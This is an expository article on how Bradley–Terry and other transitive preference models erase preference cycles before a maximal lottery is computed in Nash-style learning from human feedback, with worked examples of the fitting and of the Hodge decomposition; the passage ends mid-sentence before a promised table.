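# How Bradley–Terry and other transitive preference models remove cycles before a maximal lottery is computed

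## Preference cycles, maximal lotteries and the model that stands between them

In voting theory, a maximal lottery is a way to choose among several options using only pairwise comparisons. It gives each option a probability instead of naming one winner, and the probabilities are chosen so that no other assignment beats them more than half the time. Economists and mathematicians studied the idea for decades as a rule for elections and committees. Researchers who train language models on human feedback have since taken it up, partly because a language model already draws its answers from a probability distribution, and partly because the people who judge those answers disagree.

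In most of this work, researchers first fit a statistical model of people's preferences to a limited number of comparisons, then compute the lottery from the model's predictions. The form of the model therefore limits which lotteries can result, and it limits them most when preferences form a cycle.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) treat each pick as a sample from an underlying probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. For a fixed prompt and a fixed list of responses, these probabilities form a square table called the preference matrix. The entry in row A and column B is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The entry in row B and column A is one minus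 that, if an indifferent annotator counts as half a vote each way.

The majority margin of A over B is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. It runs from −1 (everyone prefers B) to 1 (everyone prefers A), and a 60–40 split in favor of A gives a margin of 0.2. A (strict) Condorcet winner is a response with a positive margin over every other response, while a weak Condorcet winner may tie with some of them.

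There need not be a Condorcet winner at all. The Marquis de Condorcet made this point in his 1785 *Essay* on majority decisions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates it with three equal groups of voters:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | x | y | z |
| One third | y | z | x |
| One third | z | x | y |

The first and third groups prefer x to y, so x beats y by two thirds to one third. The first and second groups prefer y to z, and the second and third prefer z to x, with the same two-thirds majority. This is a preference cycle, in which a majority prefers each option to the next and the last to the first. Each voter ranks the options consistently, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined.

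*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a version closer to how people rate text. Three annotators each score three responses. The first annotator gives them 2, 1 and 3, the second 4, 6 and 5, and the third 9, 8 and 7. Each annotator prefers whichever response they scored higher, yet two out of three prefer the first response to the second, two out of three the second to the third, and two out of three the third to the first. No single score per response can represent these majority preferences, even though each annotator's own preferences fit such scores exactly.

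### A lottery that no other lottery beats

In a preference cycle, for every response there is another that a majority prefers. The maximal lottery method avoids this problem by comparing probability distributions over responses instead of single responses.

A maximal lottery can be defined using a two-player game. Each player chooses a response without seeing the other's choice, and a randomly drawn annotator says which response is better. The winner gains one point and the loser loses one. For any two responses, the first player's average gain is the majority margin of their response over the opponent's. Players may also choose at random. If the first draws from a distribution p and the second from a distribution q, the first player's average gain is the sum, over all pairs of responses y and y′, of p(y) × M(y, y′) × q(y′), where M is the table of margins. A maximal lottery is a distribution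 p for which this sum is never negative, whatever q the opponent picks.

The game is zero-sum, because one player gains what the other loses, and symmetric, because both choose from the same list under the same rules. A player who copies the opponent's distribution breaks even on average, so neither player can guarantee an average payoff above zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some distribution guarantees an average payoff of at least zero. If both players use such a distribution, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. A routine linear program finds such a distribution by choosing the probabilities that make the worst average margin against any single response as large as possible. Checking single responses is enough, because the margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its members.

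If some response W is a strict Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery is the one that always chooses W. This lottery never has a negative average margin against any other. Every other lottery puts some weight on responses that lose to W, so its average margin against W is negative. When the top responses form a cycle, each of them loses to another, so the maximal lottery has to divide its weight among several responses. Responses that lose to every member of the cycle get no weight.

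*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) adds that the maximal lottery is unique in almost all cases, for instance whenever the number of voters is odd. It also reports simulations of how often mixing happens. With 15 voters and a spatial model of opinion common in political science, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three alternatives but only 59% with fifty. Under several such models with up to 30 alternatives, the lotteries still spread over fewer than four alternatives on average. These electorates were simulated, and language-model annotators may behave quite differently.

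### From voting theory to language models

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in a 1965 paper. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, independently developed them in more detail as a procedure that turns paired-comparison ballots into a lottery and draws the winner from it. Political scientists, computer scientists and others have since rediscovered them several times.

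Maximal lotteries are appealing partly because of their axiomatic properties. Brandl and his co-authors proved that, among randomised voting rules that meet a few mild conditions, only maximal lotteries satisfy two further requirements. The first is that if two separate groups of voters would each accept a given lottery, the combined group must accept it too. The second is that adding variants of one option must not change the chances of the others. This second requirement seems well suited to language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways, but Halpern and colleagues point out that it protects only against exact duplicates. Near-duplicates can still shift the lottery, however similar they are to the original.

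Maximal lotteries entered alignment through Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model that scores each response separately, then train the language model to earn high scores. Munos and colleagues instead train the language model to win comparisons. They treat it as a policy, a distribution over responses for each prompt, and look for the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival policy is as high as possible. Since a win rate equals (1 + margin)/2, this policy is the maximal lottery for a single prompt with a finite list of responses.

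Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved the connection, assuming that annotators with no preference pick at random. In a small experiment, they invented a population with a three-way cycle over the colours red, green and blue, drew 2,048 comparisons from it, and trained copies of Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter language model, to name a favourite colour. The copy trained with a method from the Nash family named each colour about a third of the time, while the copy trained with standard RLHF named green every time, although the population did not favour green overall.

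There is also a welfare argument for the maximal lottery. Suppose each annotator gets some hidden benefit from each response and chooses noisily, but more reliably when the difference in benefit is large. No rule that uses only the comparisons can always find the response with the highest average benefit. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Gölz and co-authors on the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the average benefit a rule delivers. When choices depend sharply on benefit, the maximal lottery's worst-case ratio is about half that sharpness, and no other rule that uses one comparison per annotator does better to leading order. Standard reward learning, with no penalty for drifting from the original model, has a worst-case ratio at least about twice as large.

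In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the maximal lottery to compare whole models instead of single responses. They found that it is highly sensitive to differences among annotators and can favour models that do very badly for particular groups of users or on particular tasks, so they propose a more robust variant. Their objection is to the lottery as a target, whereas the difficulty with cycles arises earlier, even for someone who wants exactly the maximal lottery.

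### Two stages

The definitions above assume that the preference matrix is known, but in practice no developer has it. A language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses to a prompt, and annotators see only a few of the possible pairs, so most entries in the matrix have no data and must be filled in some other way.

In the first stage, developers collect comparisons and fit a preference model, a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns an estimated probability that people prefer the first response to the second. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two responses, then training it on human comparisons. Their model processes both responses together. The Bradley–Terry model, a more common choice in alignment, gives each response its own score and calculates every probability from the difference between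 two scores.

In the second stage the developers compute an equilibrium. The algorithm draws one response from the current policy and another from an opponent policy, uses the preference model to judge which is better, and adjusts the current policy slightly towards responses that win. Working versions also penalise a policy for moving far from the original language model, which pulls the result away from the maximal lottery and towards the original model's behaviour. Without the penalty, and with a short list of responses, the target is the maximal lottery of the fitted matrix.

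The second stage computes the maximal lottery of the fitted matrix, not of the population's. It collects no new human judgments, so every win and loss is the model's estimate. (Munos and colleagues describe a variant that asks people about each new pair directly, but it needs people available throughout training.) The equilibrium computation works on any matrix in which opposite entries add up to one, and its guarantee of never losing on average applies to the win probabilities in that matrix. If those probabilities are close to the true ones, the guarantee carries over approximately. If the fitting has changed the structure of people's preferences, the second stage cannot detect the change.

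### A worked example

Take one prompt with three responses, A, B and C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Each entry below is the probability that an annotator prefers the row's response to the column's:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Majorities run from A to B to C and back to A, so there is no Condorcet winner. The margins round the loop are 0.2 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. Call the lottery's shares a, b and c. It must not lose on average to any single response, which gives three conditions:

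- Against A, the share on B loses by 0.2 and the share on C wins by 0.2, so 0.2c − 0.2b ≥ 0. Hence c is at least b.
- Against B, the share on A wins by 0.2 and the share on C loses by 0.8, so 0.2a − 0.8c ≥ 0. Hence a is at least 4c.
- Against C, the share on A loses by 0.2 and the share on B wins by 0.8, so 0.8b − 0.2a ≥ 0. Hence a is at most 4b.

The last two conditions together imply that c is at most b, and the condition against A implies that c is at least b, so b and c are equal and a is four times each of them. Since the shares add up to one, the only solution is A with probability 2/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/6. This lottery breaks even exactly against each of the three responses.

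A gets the most weight even though its only majority win is narrow. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the margin between B and C is the largest. Only C beats A, and B beats C by so much that a small share of B is enough to offset C's advantage over A. The weights depend on the sizes of the margins as well as their directions. Kreweras's original version used only the winner of each contest, and on this matrix it would give each response one third.

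Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a population of such people the three percentages can add up to at most 200. In the example they add up to 210, so at least one annotator in ten must have circular preferences, perhaps because they judge different pairs by different qualities. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s whether people really have circular preferences. It makes no difference to the lottery because, as Brandl and colleagues note, maximal lotteries do not require individual preferences to be transitive.

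The second stage would return the 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 lottery if it received the true matrix, but it receives the output of the model fitted in the first stage. The lottery is mixed only because the three majorities form a cycle, so a model that cannot represent cycles removes the basis for the mixture before the second stage begins.

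## Why one score per response rules out cycles

In the Bradley–Terry model, the scores (or rewards) r(y) and r(y′) of two responses to the same prompt determine the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at t = 0. Equal scores therefore give a response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only score differences.

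Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). In alignment, the scores usually come from a neural network, so developers can score responses that no annotator has seen. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about annotators that leads to the formula. Each response has a fixed value, and each annotator perceives that value plus a personal error and picks the response that seems better. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry.

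### The sum around a loop

The odds of a preference are its probability divided by the probability of the reverse, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The log-odds are zero at 50%, positive when a majority prefers the first response and negative when a majority prefers the second. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y over y′ equal r(y) − r(y′), the difference between the two responses' scores.

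Going round a loop of three responses and adding up the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A gives

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one response is preferred to another are the difference between their scores. Around a loop of any length, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the log-odds sum to zero. In a preference cycle, every one of these log-odds is positive, so their sum cannot be zero. No choice of scores can therefore produce a cycle. In the worked example, majorities of 60%, 90% and 60% give log-odds of about 0.41, 2.20 and 0.41, which sum to about 3.0.

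Conversely, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that if the log-odds sum to zero round every triangle of responses, some set of scores reproduces them all. The proof takes any response as a reference and scores each response by its log-odds against that reference. Because the log-odds sum to zero round the triangle formed by the reference and any two other responses, the log-odds between those two equal the difference of their scores. Annotators rarely compare every pair, and Xing (2026) covers that case in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If a chain of comparisons connects all the responses, scores can reproduce the observed log-odds if and only if these sum to zero round every loop of compared pairs, including loops of more than three responses.

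Suppose that one response in a finite set, W, scores higher than all the others. Its log-odds against every other response are then positive, so W is a strict Condorcet winner of the fitted matrix, whatever the population's actual preferences are. The only maximal lottery of that matrix therefore always chooses W. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, computing the equilibrium just means finding the response with the highest score, as ordinary reward maximisation does.

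Ties change this only slightly. If several responses share the top score, the model predicts 50% between any two of them and a majority for each of them over every other response. Every distribution over the top-scored responses is then a maximal lottery, including one that puts all its weight on a single response. A tied matrix can therefore have a mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't determine the shares, whereas the cycle in the worked example fixed them at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A drift penalty would determine them by keeping the tied responses in the same proportions as in the original model, since they have equal win rates against any opponent. Even a small difference in score breaks a tie. A lead of 0.01 predicts a majority of only 50.25%, but the maximal lottery then puts all its weight on the leader.

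### How two probabilities fix the third

Because log-odds add, odds multiply. If the model predicts that 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and if it predicts that 90% prefer B to C, the odds are 9 to 1. The odds of A over C must then be 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, write the rule directly in probabilities:

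Under Bradley–Terry, the probabilities that A is preferred over B and B over C determine the probability that A is preferred over C:

P(A over C) = P(A over B) × P(B over C) / (1 + 2 × P(A over B) × P(B over C) − P(A over B) − P(B over C)).

With 0.6 and 0.9 this is 0.54/0.58, again about 0.93. The answer is the same whichever response links A and C, so the model cannot represent anything specific to that pair. In the worked example, annotators prefer A to C only 40% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the other two majorities therefore overestimates this one by 53 percentage points, and the fitting procedure determines how the error is spread across the pairs.

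The model also restricts how many numbers can vary freely. A preference matrix for n responses has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries, one for each pair. The model has n scores, but only n − 1 are free because adding the same constant to every score changes no preference. For three responses, the model has two free numbers and the matrix has three, and the missing number is the sum around the loop. For ten responses, the model has 9 and the matrix has 45, and for a hundred, the counts are 99 and 4,950.

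Developers have a good reason to accept such a tight restriction, because they have few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot on average. In reward modelling, annotators typically see each response in a single comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. With a score for each response, developers can estimate preferences between many pairs from a few comparisons, but they must assume that preferences add up in the way the formula requires.

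### Changes that leave the limit in place

Other S-shaped curves rule out cycles just as the logistic curve does. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models in which P(y preferred to y′) = F(r(y) − r(y′)) for some symmetric curve F that rises from 0 to 1. The logistic curve gives Bradley–Terry, and the cumulative normal curve gives the Thurstone model of 1927, which in Sun and colleagues' account corresponds to annotators whose errors follow a normal distribution. The Thurstone model turns 60% and 90% into about 94% for A over C, close to the 93% from Bradley–Terry. Any such curve gives a strict majority only to the response with the higher score, so a cycle would need A's score to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible.

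Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, learns the curve from the data, alternating between updating the scores and updating the curve. In tests on football, baseball and tennis results, this improved the ranking of players and teams in most cases. The learned curve must still be symmetric and never decrease, but it may be flat around zero, so two responses with different scores can tie. Suppose responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, and the curve stays at one half until the lead exceeds 1. Then A ties with B and B ties with C, while A beats C. Any mixture of A and B is a maximal lottery, but so is A alone. Learning the curve can add ties of this kind but no strict cycle, and always choosing the top-scored response remains an equilibrium.

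Using a larger reward network or more comparisons does not help either. Wills and colleagues measure how far a model's average logistic loss (the usual training objective) exceeds the loss of the true probabilities. Their upper bound on this excess has one term that shrinks as the network grows, another that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and a third that depends only on people's preferences. The third term is the average squared sum round a random triangle of responses, divided by 24. They also prove that if true and predicted probabilities all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, the excess loss cannot fall below a fixed multiple of that average squared sum. For probabilities between 10% and 90%, the multiple is 1/600, far below the upper bound's 1/24, so the theorems establish a minimum excess loss but constrain its size only loosely.

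Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it still gives each response a score, or implicit reward. The score is τ × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the response's probability under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under the original model, and τ is a positive constant. The training objective applies the logistic function to differences between these scores, so DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry form, as both Wills and colleagues and Xing observe. The differences sum to zero around any loop of responses, as they do with explicit rewards.

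These models cannot represent cycles because of how they compare responses. The network that computes r(y) can be any size and can use the prompt and every detail of the response, but it reduces each response to one number before comparing it with another, and the comparison only subtracts one number from the other. Models that can represent cycles, such as the General Preference Model described in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), replace the subtraction with a different rule.

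### Orders that no score reproduces exactly

Ruling out cycles is only part of what the Bradley–Terry formula does. Statisticians have defined several weaker conditions that also guarantee a consistent order, and Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, set them out as nested classes of matrices:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires an order of the responses in which no majority ever prefers a lower-placed response to a higher-placed one.
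- Moderate stochastic transitivity adds that if A stands above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the two probabilities in between (A over B, B over C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires a higher-placed response to do at least as well as a lower-placed one against every opponent. A must then beat C at least as often as the larger of the two.

Every model of the form F(r(y) − r(y′)) satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and Bradley–Terry is one such model. Strong lies inside moderate, moderate inside weak, and weak inside the set of all preference matrices. The worked example shows the whole arrangement if A over B stays at 60%, B over C stays at 90%, and only the probability of A over C changes:

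| A preferred to C | Narrowest class that contains the matrix | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| about 93.1% | Bradley–Terry | A |
| any other value from 90% up | strong stochastic transitivity | A |
| 60% to just under 90% | moderate stochastic transitivity | A |
| just over 50% to just under 60% | weak stochastic transitivity | A |
| below 50% | none of these (a preference cycle) | a mixture of all three |

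Bradley–Terry allows only one value in the range from 50% to 100%. The lottery picks A with certainty throughout that range, so weak stochastic transitivity is enough to make the equilibrium a single response, ties aside. A far more flexible model than Bradley–Terry would still remove every mixed lottery if it guaranteed an order over the responses.

Setting A over C at 60% gives a small matrix with a consistent order and no exact scores:

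| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

This example belongs to a family that *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) uses to criticise the Elo rating of chess players, which is Bradley–Terry on a different scale. A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the order is A, B, C. But the log-odds round the loop sum to about 2.2, and Bradley–Terry requires them to sum to zero. Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing function of the score difference would not help, because B beats C more often than A does, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

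Xing offers one explanation of how such a matrix could arise even among annotators who agree on what makes a response good. Xing models the log-odds for each pair as the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the comparison receives. If every pair receives the same attention, one score per response can reproduce the log-odds exactly. But if A is much better than C for a reason that is hard to spot, such as a subtle factual error in C, annotators split almost evenly on that pair while easily separating B from C, and the log-odds around the loop no longer sum to zero.

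Even strong stochastic transitivity does not guarantee that scores exist. With three responses, a suitably bent curve can match any value from 90% up in the table, but with four there are matrices that no curve can match. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Buyers always take the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise choose, with some randomness, by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so the score gap between cars 1 and 2 must be wider than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between 1 and 3 must be wider than the gap between 2 and 4, so car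 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it travels 12 kilometres further per litre. Shah and colleagues prove that for any number of items from four up, some strongly transitive matrices stay a fixed average distance away from every score model, whatever its curve.

### Getting the order right and getting the probabilities right

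The claim that a reward model "can represent" a set of preferences can mean two things, which people often confuse. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that rewards preserve the majority's order: whenever a majority prefers y to y′, y has the higher reward. Without ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no preference cycle. Wills and colleagues and Xing also require the rewards to reproduce the preference probabilities, so the log-odds must sum to zero around every loop, which is a much stricter condition. The 60–60–90 matrix has rewards in the first sense but not the second, so the absence of cycles does not imply that Bradley–Terry fits.

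How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to get the order right, since changing the scores without changing their order doesn't change which response is best. The same applies to the maximal lottery when the population has a consistent order. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C predict 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 88% for A over C. If the true values are 60%, 90% and 60%, every prediction is wrong, but the maximal lottery of the predicted matrix is still A, which is correct.

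However, a Bradley–Terry model is trained to match probabilities, so the fit may choose scores that match them more closely on average over scores that put the responses in the right order. Even when the order is right, the probabilities affect the final policy if there is a penalty for drifting from the original model, because the size of each predicted advantage is then balanced against that penalty.

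## What fitting does to the cyclic part of the data

Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If some set of scores reproduces the true preference matrix, the fitted matrix approaches it as comparisons accumulate. If no set of scores does, the model is misspecified, but the procedure still returns a score for every response. These scores describe the Bradley–Terry population closest to the real one.

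### The preferences that a dataset encodes

A preference dataset is a list of records, each containing a prompt, the response an annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the distribution of these records and do not assume that scores exist. For a given prompt, let f(y, y′) be the share of records in which annotators chose y and rejected y′. The data then encode a preference probability for every pair that annotators compared:

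P(y preferred to y′) = f(y, y′) / (f(y, y′) + f(y′, y)).

These probabilities are the entries of the preference matrix. The sum f(y, y′) + f(y′, y) is the share of records that involve this pair. The shares for all pairs form the comparison distribution, which reflects what the developers chose to show, while the preference probabilities reflect the annotators' judgments.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the encoded preferences are Bradley–Terry exactly when each response y has a positive number h(y) such that f(y, y′)/f(y′, y) = h(y)/h(y′) for every compared pair. The score of y is then log h(y). These ratios are the odds, so under Bradley–Terry they multiply to 1 around every loop, and the log-odds sum to zero. In the worked example the odds multiply to 20.25, so its preferences are not Bradley–Terry.

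The condition always holds if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other. A developer might take every "chosen" response from a strong model and every "rejected" one from a weak model, without asking anyone to compare them. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. Data built this way have no cyclic part, even if people's preferences among the responses are cyclic. When annotators see both responses and pick one, whether a response is chosen depends on the other response in the pair, so the condition may not hold.

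### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Training minimizes the average logistic loss, which for each record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. To find out what this achieves when the model is wrong, Pukdee and colleagues group the records by pair. If a fraction p of annotators prefer the first response and the model predicts q, the average loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This splits into two terms. One is the entropy of p, which measures how divided the annotators are and does not depend on the scores. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the truth:

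D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. It grows without limit as the model's probability for a choice approaches 1 when some annotators do not make that choice.

The theorem then follows by averaging over pairs. If no response is ever compared with itself, the training loss equals a constant plus the average divergence, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparison distribution. Maximum likelihood therefore returns the Bradley–Terry matrix with the smallest average divergence from the true matrix. When the true preferences are Bradley–Terry, this divergence is zero and the model recovers the correct probability for every compared pair. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited data and perfect optimization, so more annotation brings a misspecified model closer to this nearest matrix, which still differs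 from the true one.

Suppose annotators compare all three pairs in the worked example equally often. The model that matches the data for A over B and B over C, and therefore predicts 93% for A over C, has an average divergence of 0.320 (using natural logarithms), all of it from the pair A and C. A model with three equal scores, which predicts 50% for every pair, has a lower average divergence of 0.136. The best Bradley–Terry model lowers it to 0.095 but doesn't match the data for any of the three pairs.

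The average includes only pairs that annotators compared. If developers never showed annotators A and C together, the first of these models would have a divergence of zero, and its 93% would go untested. A loop of responses can raise the training loss only if annotators compare every pair in it. When annotators see each response in only one comparison, as they typically do in reward modelling, they never compare every pair in a loop, so a low training loss is no evidence that preferences are free of cycles.

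### Fitted wins equal observed wins

The minimum has a simple description. Let w(y, y′) be the pair's weight in the comparison distribution. Raising the score r(y) by a tiny amount changes the loss on this pair, per unit of score, by w(y, y′) times the predicted probability that y wins minus the true one. At the minimum these changes must cancel for each response, which gives

Σ w(y, y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ w(y, y′) P(y preferred to y′),

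where both sums run over the other responses y′. The right side is the rate at which y wins in the data, and the left side is the rate the model expects. If all pairs have the same weight, the weights cancel, and the right side becomes y's win count, the sum of its probabilities of being preferred to each of the others. The fitted model reproduces every win count exactly, even when it gets every individual probability wrong.

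Elo chess ratings obey the same equation. The loser of each game gives rating points to the winner, and gives more when the result was a surprise. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) show in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that the ratings stop moving on average exactly when expected and actual wins agree. They also prove that the equation has a single solution, apart from adding a constant to all ratings, provided that the games connect all the players, even when players beat each other in a cycle. A cycle therefore does not make the fit unstable or give it several solutions. It does make the solution depend on how often each pair meets, so changing those frequencies can change which response ranks first.

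With a finite dataset, the scores can also diverge to infinity, for example if one response wins all its comparisons. This cannot happen if, however the responses are divided into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. Ford stated this condition in 1957, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) uses it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* (Butler and Whelan, 2004) uses graph theory to handle datasets that fail the condition, where some fitted probabilities are 0 or 1.

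The exact match of wins also assumes that each response's score can vary independently. A reward network shares its parameters among all responses, so it matches only the combinations of wins that those parameters can adjust. For example, if the score includes a term proportional to length, the fitted model reproduces the average difference in length between winners and losers, but it may still predict too many or too few wins for a particular response.

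### The fit of the worked example

If annotators again compare all three pairs equally often, A's win count is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, B's is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and C's is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. With A's score set to zero, A's expected wins equal 1.0 only if B's score is s and C's is −s for some s. B's expected wins are then σ(s) against A and σ(2s) against C. These must add up to 1.3, so s ≈ 0.417. The scores are therefore about 0.417 for B, 0 for A and −0.417 for C.

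The fitted model predicts that 60.3% of annotators prefer B to A, 60.3% prefer A to C and 69.7% prefer B to C. Two of the three majorities have changed sides. Written in the direction of the original cycle, the probabilities are:

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.397 | 0.203 |
| B over C | 0.900 | 0.697 | 0.203 |
| C over A | 0.600 | 0.397 | 0.203 |

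The divergence explains why the fitted model reverses the two 60% majorities. Scores cannot preserve all three majorities, and under this loss the 90% majority outweighs the two 60% ones. On each 60% majority, the model's divergence is 0.083, which is worse than the 0.020 of a coin flip. On the 90% majority, its divergence is 0.119, much better than the coin flip's 0.368.

The three differences are equal because the win counts match, which means that the differences between true and fitted probabilities must add up to zero for each response. If the model lowers A's probability of beating B, it must raise A's probability of beating C by the same amount. Three responses form only one loop, so the difference is the same size for every pair. With more responses, the differences combine contributions from many loops. Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons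 data* gives the number of independent loops among n responses as (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, which is 36 for ten responses and 4,851 for a hundred. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the differences add up to zero only after each is multiplied by its pair's weight.

The direction of the cyclic flow does not affect the fit. Suppose annotators compare each pair 100 times, and A beats B 60 times, B beats C 90 times and C beats A 60 times. Reversing one of each of these three verdicts gives every response one more win and one more loss in place of an earlier win, so its win total and fitted score stay the same. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth use this swap in presenting Bühlmann and Huber's 1963 result, which derives the Bradley–Terry model from the requirement that win totals contain all the information about the scores.

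Reversing 50 such loops leaves A beating B 10 times, B beating C 40 times and C beating A 10 times. Majorities now prefer B to A, A to C and C to B, the reverse of the original cycle, but the win totals are still 100, 130 and 70, so the fitted scores are identical. The maximal lottery gives A, B and C shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in the original population and 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9 in the new one. After fitting, the second stage receives the same matrix in both cases and puts all its weight on B.

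Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, describe the Bradley–Terry matrix as the one with the highest total entropy among all matrices with the same win counts, so its predictions are as uncertain as those counts allow. They learned the argument from a 1988 paper by Harry Joe and use it to prove that essentially every possible list of win counts belongs to some Bradley–Terry model. In the worked example, the matrices with the right win counts differ only in how much flow goes round the loop, and the fitted matrix has the amount that makes the annotators' choices least predictable.

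Individual verdicts can still form loops after fitting. If three annotators each judge a different pair, the chance that they pick A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 32%, and the chance of the reverse loop is under 2%. Under the fitted model, each loop has a probability of 11%. The two directions are equally likely for any three responses in any Bradley–Terry model, a property that Luce and Suppes called the product rule. A dataset drawn from such a model therefore still contains many loops, but they are sampling noise.

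### Splitting the log-odds

The leftover flow of 0.203 depends on the fitting method as well as on the data. A different method separates the cyclic part from the log-odds directly. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, apply a theorem from geometry, the Hodge decomposition, to tables of pairwise comparisons. It works for any table whose entries change sign when the two items are swapped, and the log-odds of preferences form such a table. Every entry splits into two terms:

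log-odds of y over y′ = (s(y) − s(y′)) + c(y, y′).

The first term is the transitive part, made up of score differences. The second is the cyclic part, whose entries add up to zero for each response, so it is again a flow around loops. The split is unique up to a constant added to all the scores. The scores s minimize the sum of the squared residuals c(y, y′)², with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it.

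When all pairs have equal weight, the solution needs no iteration. Each response's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses. In the worked example, A has log-odds of 0.405 against B and −0.405 against C, so its score is 0. B has −0.405 against A and 2.197 against C, which gives 1.792/3 = 0.597, and C's score is −0.597. The full split, up to rounding, is:

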